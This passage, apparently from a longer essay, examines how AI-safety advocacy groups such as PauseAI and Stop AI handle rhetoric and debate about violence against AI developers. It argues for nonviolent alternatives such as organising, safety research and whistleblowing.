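The distinction between calling an AI developer a murderer and warning that his work could kill everyone still matters. Calling him a murderer adds that he intends to kill, or at least that he is to blame, and many people already believe that force is the right way to stop a murderer. They can then treat him as liable to force, as the argument for violence requires, without working out what he knows or whether he is increasing the danger, which is difficult. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" leaves those questions open, and the natural response to it is to stop everyone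 from building it, which only governments could do.

Mowshowitz criticises his own side. He accepts that PauseAI sincerely opposes violence and is not responsible for everyone who posts on its server, but he thinks it should take the effects of its rhetoric more seriously. He objected to its claim that the attack showed why the world needs a thriving pause movement. PauseAI's statement says that without organised, peaceful movements there would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone". This may well be true, but so soon after an attack it can sound like a warning to support PauseAI or expect more violence. He also called a statement by Reichstadter "quite bad". By then Reichstadter no longer spoke for Stop AI, which says it removed him in 2025.

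Later in 2026 the same issue helped divide PauseAI, the global group, from PauseAI US. PauseAI withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US's leadership and said that attacking people's character was incompatible with its "fundamental commitment to nonviolence". Commenters on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* disagreed sharply, and several thought it absurd to treat criticism of character as a kind of violence, because people need to judge one another's character to decide whom to trust. Yudkowsky supported the split but said he did not endorse all of PauseAI's reasons.

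PauseAI's wording stretches the meaning of nonviolence, since harsh criticism uses no force. A group can have good reasons to avoid personal attacks without calling them violent. One commenter suggested that organisations report what companies have done, such as weakening a safety promise, and leave judgements about character to individuals. When an organisation condemns somebody, its supporters tend to repeat the condemnation without checking it. A funder's rules may also have influenced PauseAI's wording. Another commenter claimed that a major donor had refused to support anything resembling a call for violence, defined so broadly that it included jokes by fictional characters.

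The commenters also argued about whether demanding criminal trials for AI company employees amounts to a call for violence. One said it was a call for indirect violence by the state. Another replied that a civilised society uses trials in place of violence. The second commenter is right about trials under existing law, which give the accused a defence and a chance of acquittal, but punishing people for work that was legal when they did it would be different. A third commenter made the practical objection that people who expect to be tried if they lose have less reason to give up.

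### Whether to debate the question openly

Many advocates think their groups should not discuss violence at all. Techdirt reports that PauseAI and Stop AI don't even allow jokes about it. One sensible reason is that a forum that debates whether to kill people may attract those who want to. Another is that outsiders who find the debate will reasonably think the group is considering it. Open debate also weakens a taboo that most people never think about breaking.

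Others think that refusing to discuss the argument leaves it unanswered for the people most likely to act on it. One commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* said that advocates needed to understand how a potential attacker thinks in order to calm him down. The commenter proposed a version of Yudkowsky's case short enough to remember: only worldwide control of AI chips could stop superintelligence, so anything that does not bring international cooperation closer does harm. A desperate person is more likely to absorb a sentence like that than an essay of several thousand words.

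Both sides can cite the exchange on Stop AI's forum. Supporters of a taboo can say that the moderators made the group's position clear and gave the newcomer no audience or accomplices. Opponents can reply that he left with his reasoning unchallenged and, if the charges are true, acted on it a few months later. Nobody knows whether a conversation would have changed his mind. His lawyer says he was in acute psychosis at the time of the attack, in which case arguments might have made no difference.

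Moderators can combine the two approaches by forbidding anyone to advocate or plan violence, while directing people who ask about it to a published answer and then to someone who will talk to them privately. The firm "yes" was right as a rule, but it would have been better with a reason and an offer to talk. Advocates who answer the argument in public also need to state it fairly, since a reader who has already thought of a stronger version will assume they can't answer that one.

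AI safety groups also need to answer publicly because people who fear AI will hear the argument for violence anyway, mostly from opponents who call them cowards for not being violent. Yudkowsky quoted some of these taunts to address "impressionable young people" who think of themselves as humanity's defenders. He asked them to listen to their allies, not their enemies. He said the people posting the taunts expect violence to help their own side, so anyone who acts on the taunts would "play into their hands."

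This may persuade an angry young person, since it presents restraint as loyal and sensible after people posted taunts calling it cowardice. Yudkowsky does not blame everyone who disagrees with him. He notes that other supporters of AI objected to the taunts, and calls the people who posted them "bad apples and not a bad barrel". He ends the essay by saying he wants to save everyone, "Sam Altman too".

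### What frightened people can do instead

Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that the firebombing made peaceful organising more important, because it gives people "something other than violence to do". When the attack happened, Elmore was travelling to Washington for a demonstration on Capitol Hill and to meet members of Congress. In February 2026, PauseAI's organisers trained volunteers from around the world in Brussels, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. The event ended with a public conference in the European Parliament, where one of the main architects of the EU's AI law discussed its strengths and limits.

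People with technical skills can work on safety research. A comment on *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* argued that solving alignment matters more than persuading individual researchers to leave the field, since many people who see no danger will carry on regardless. Some campaigners disagree, especially about safety jobs at AI companies, which they think make a dangerous industry look responsible. Someone who fears extinction can make either choice without harming anyone.

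Employees can also speak out or leave. Current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published an open letter about the lack of safety oversight. PauseAI says that its chief executive and many of its staff and volunteers left technical jobs in the industry. California's SB 53 protects employees of the largest developers who report catastrophic risks. Whistleblowers can give governments evidence that outside campaigners lack, and a law or treaty would depend on such evidence.

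PauseAI also tries to offer hope. It rejects the label "doomer" and says that a pause is "entirely achievable". People who believe this reject premise 3 of the argument for violence, that law and treaty will not stop dangerous AI in time, and have a reason to keep campaigning. But hope alone is a poor basis for nonviolence. A campaigner who refrains from violence only because he expects to win may reconsider after a few defeats, so he also needs to believe that violence would be wrong and useless even if the campaign failed.

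Some of PauseAI's advice could have the opposite effect. Its *Communication strategy* recommends making individuals feel responsible, since "there are no adults in the room right now". This is a common way to recruit volunteers, and the same document also advises campaigners to inspire hope. But a lonely person who comes to believe that everything depends on him may decide that ordinary rules no longer apply. It would be safer to tell people they are responsible for their share of work that thousands of others are also doing.

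Nobody has shown that giving people peaceful work prevents violence. PauseAI says that Moreno-Gama took part in none of its campaigns, so we can learn little from his case about how they might have affected him. Kirchner's case is harder for the groups to explain, because he had spent more than a year organising peaceful protests when he allegedly renounced nonviolence. The protests did not keep him from despair, but the people he knew through them noticed the change and warned the police and the companies within days.
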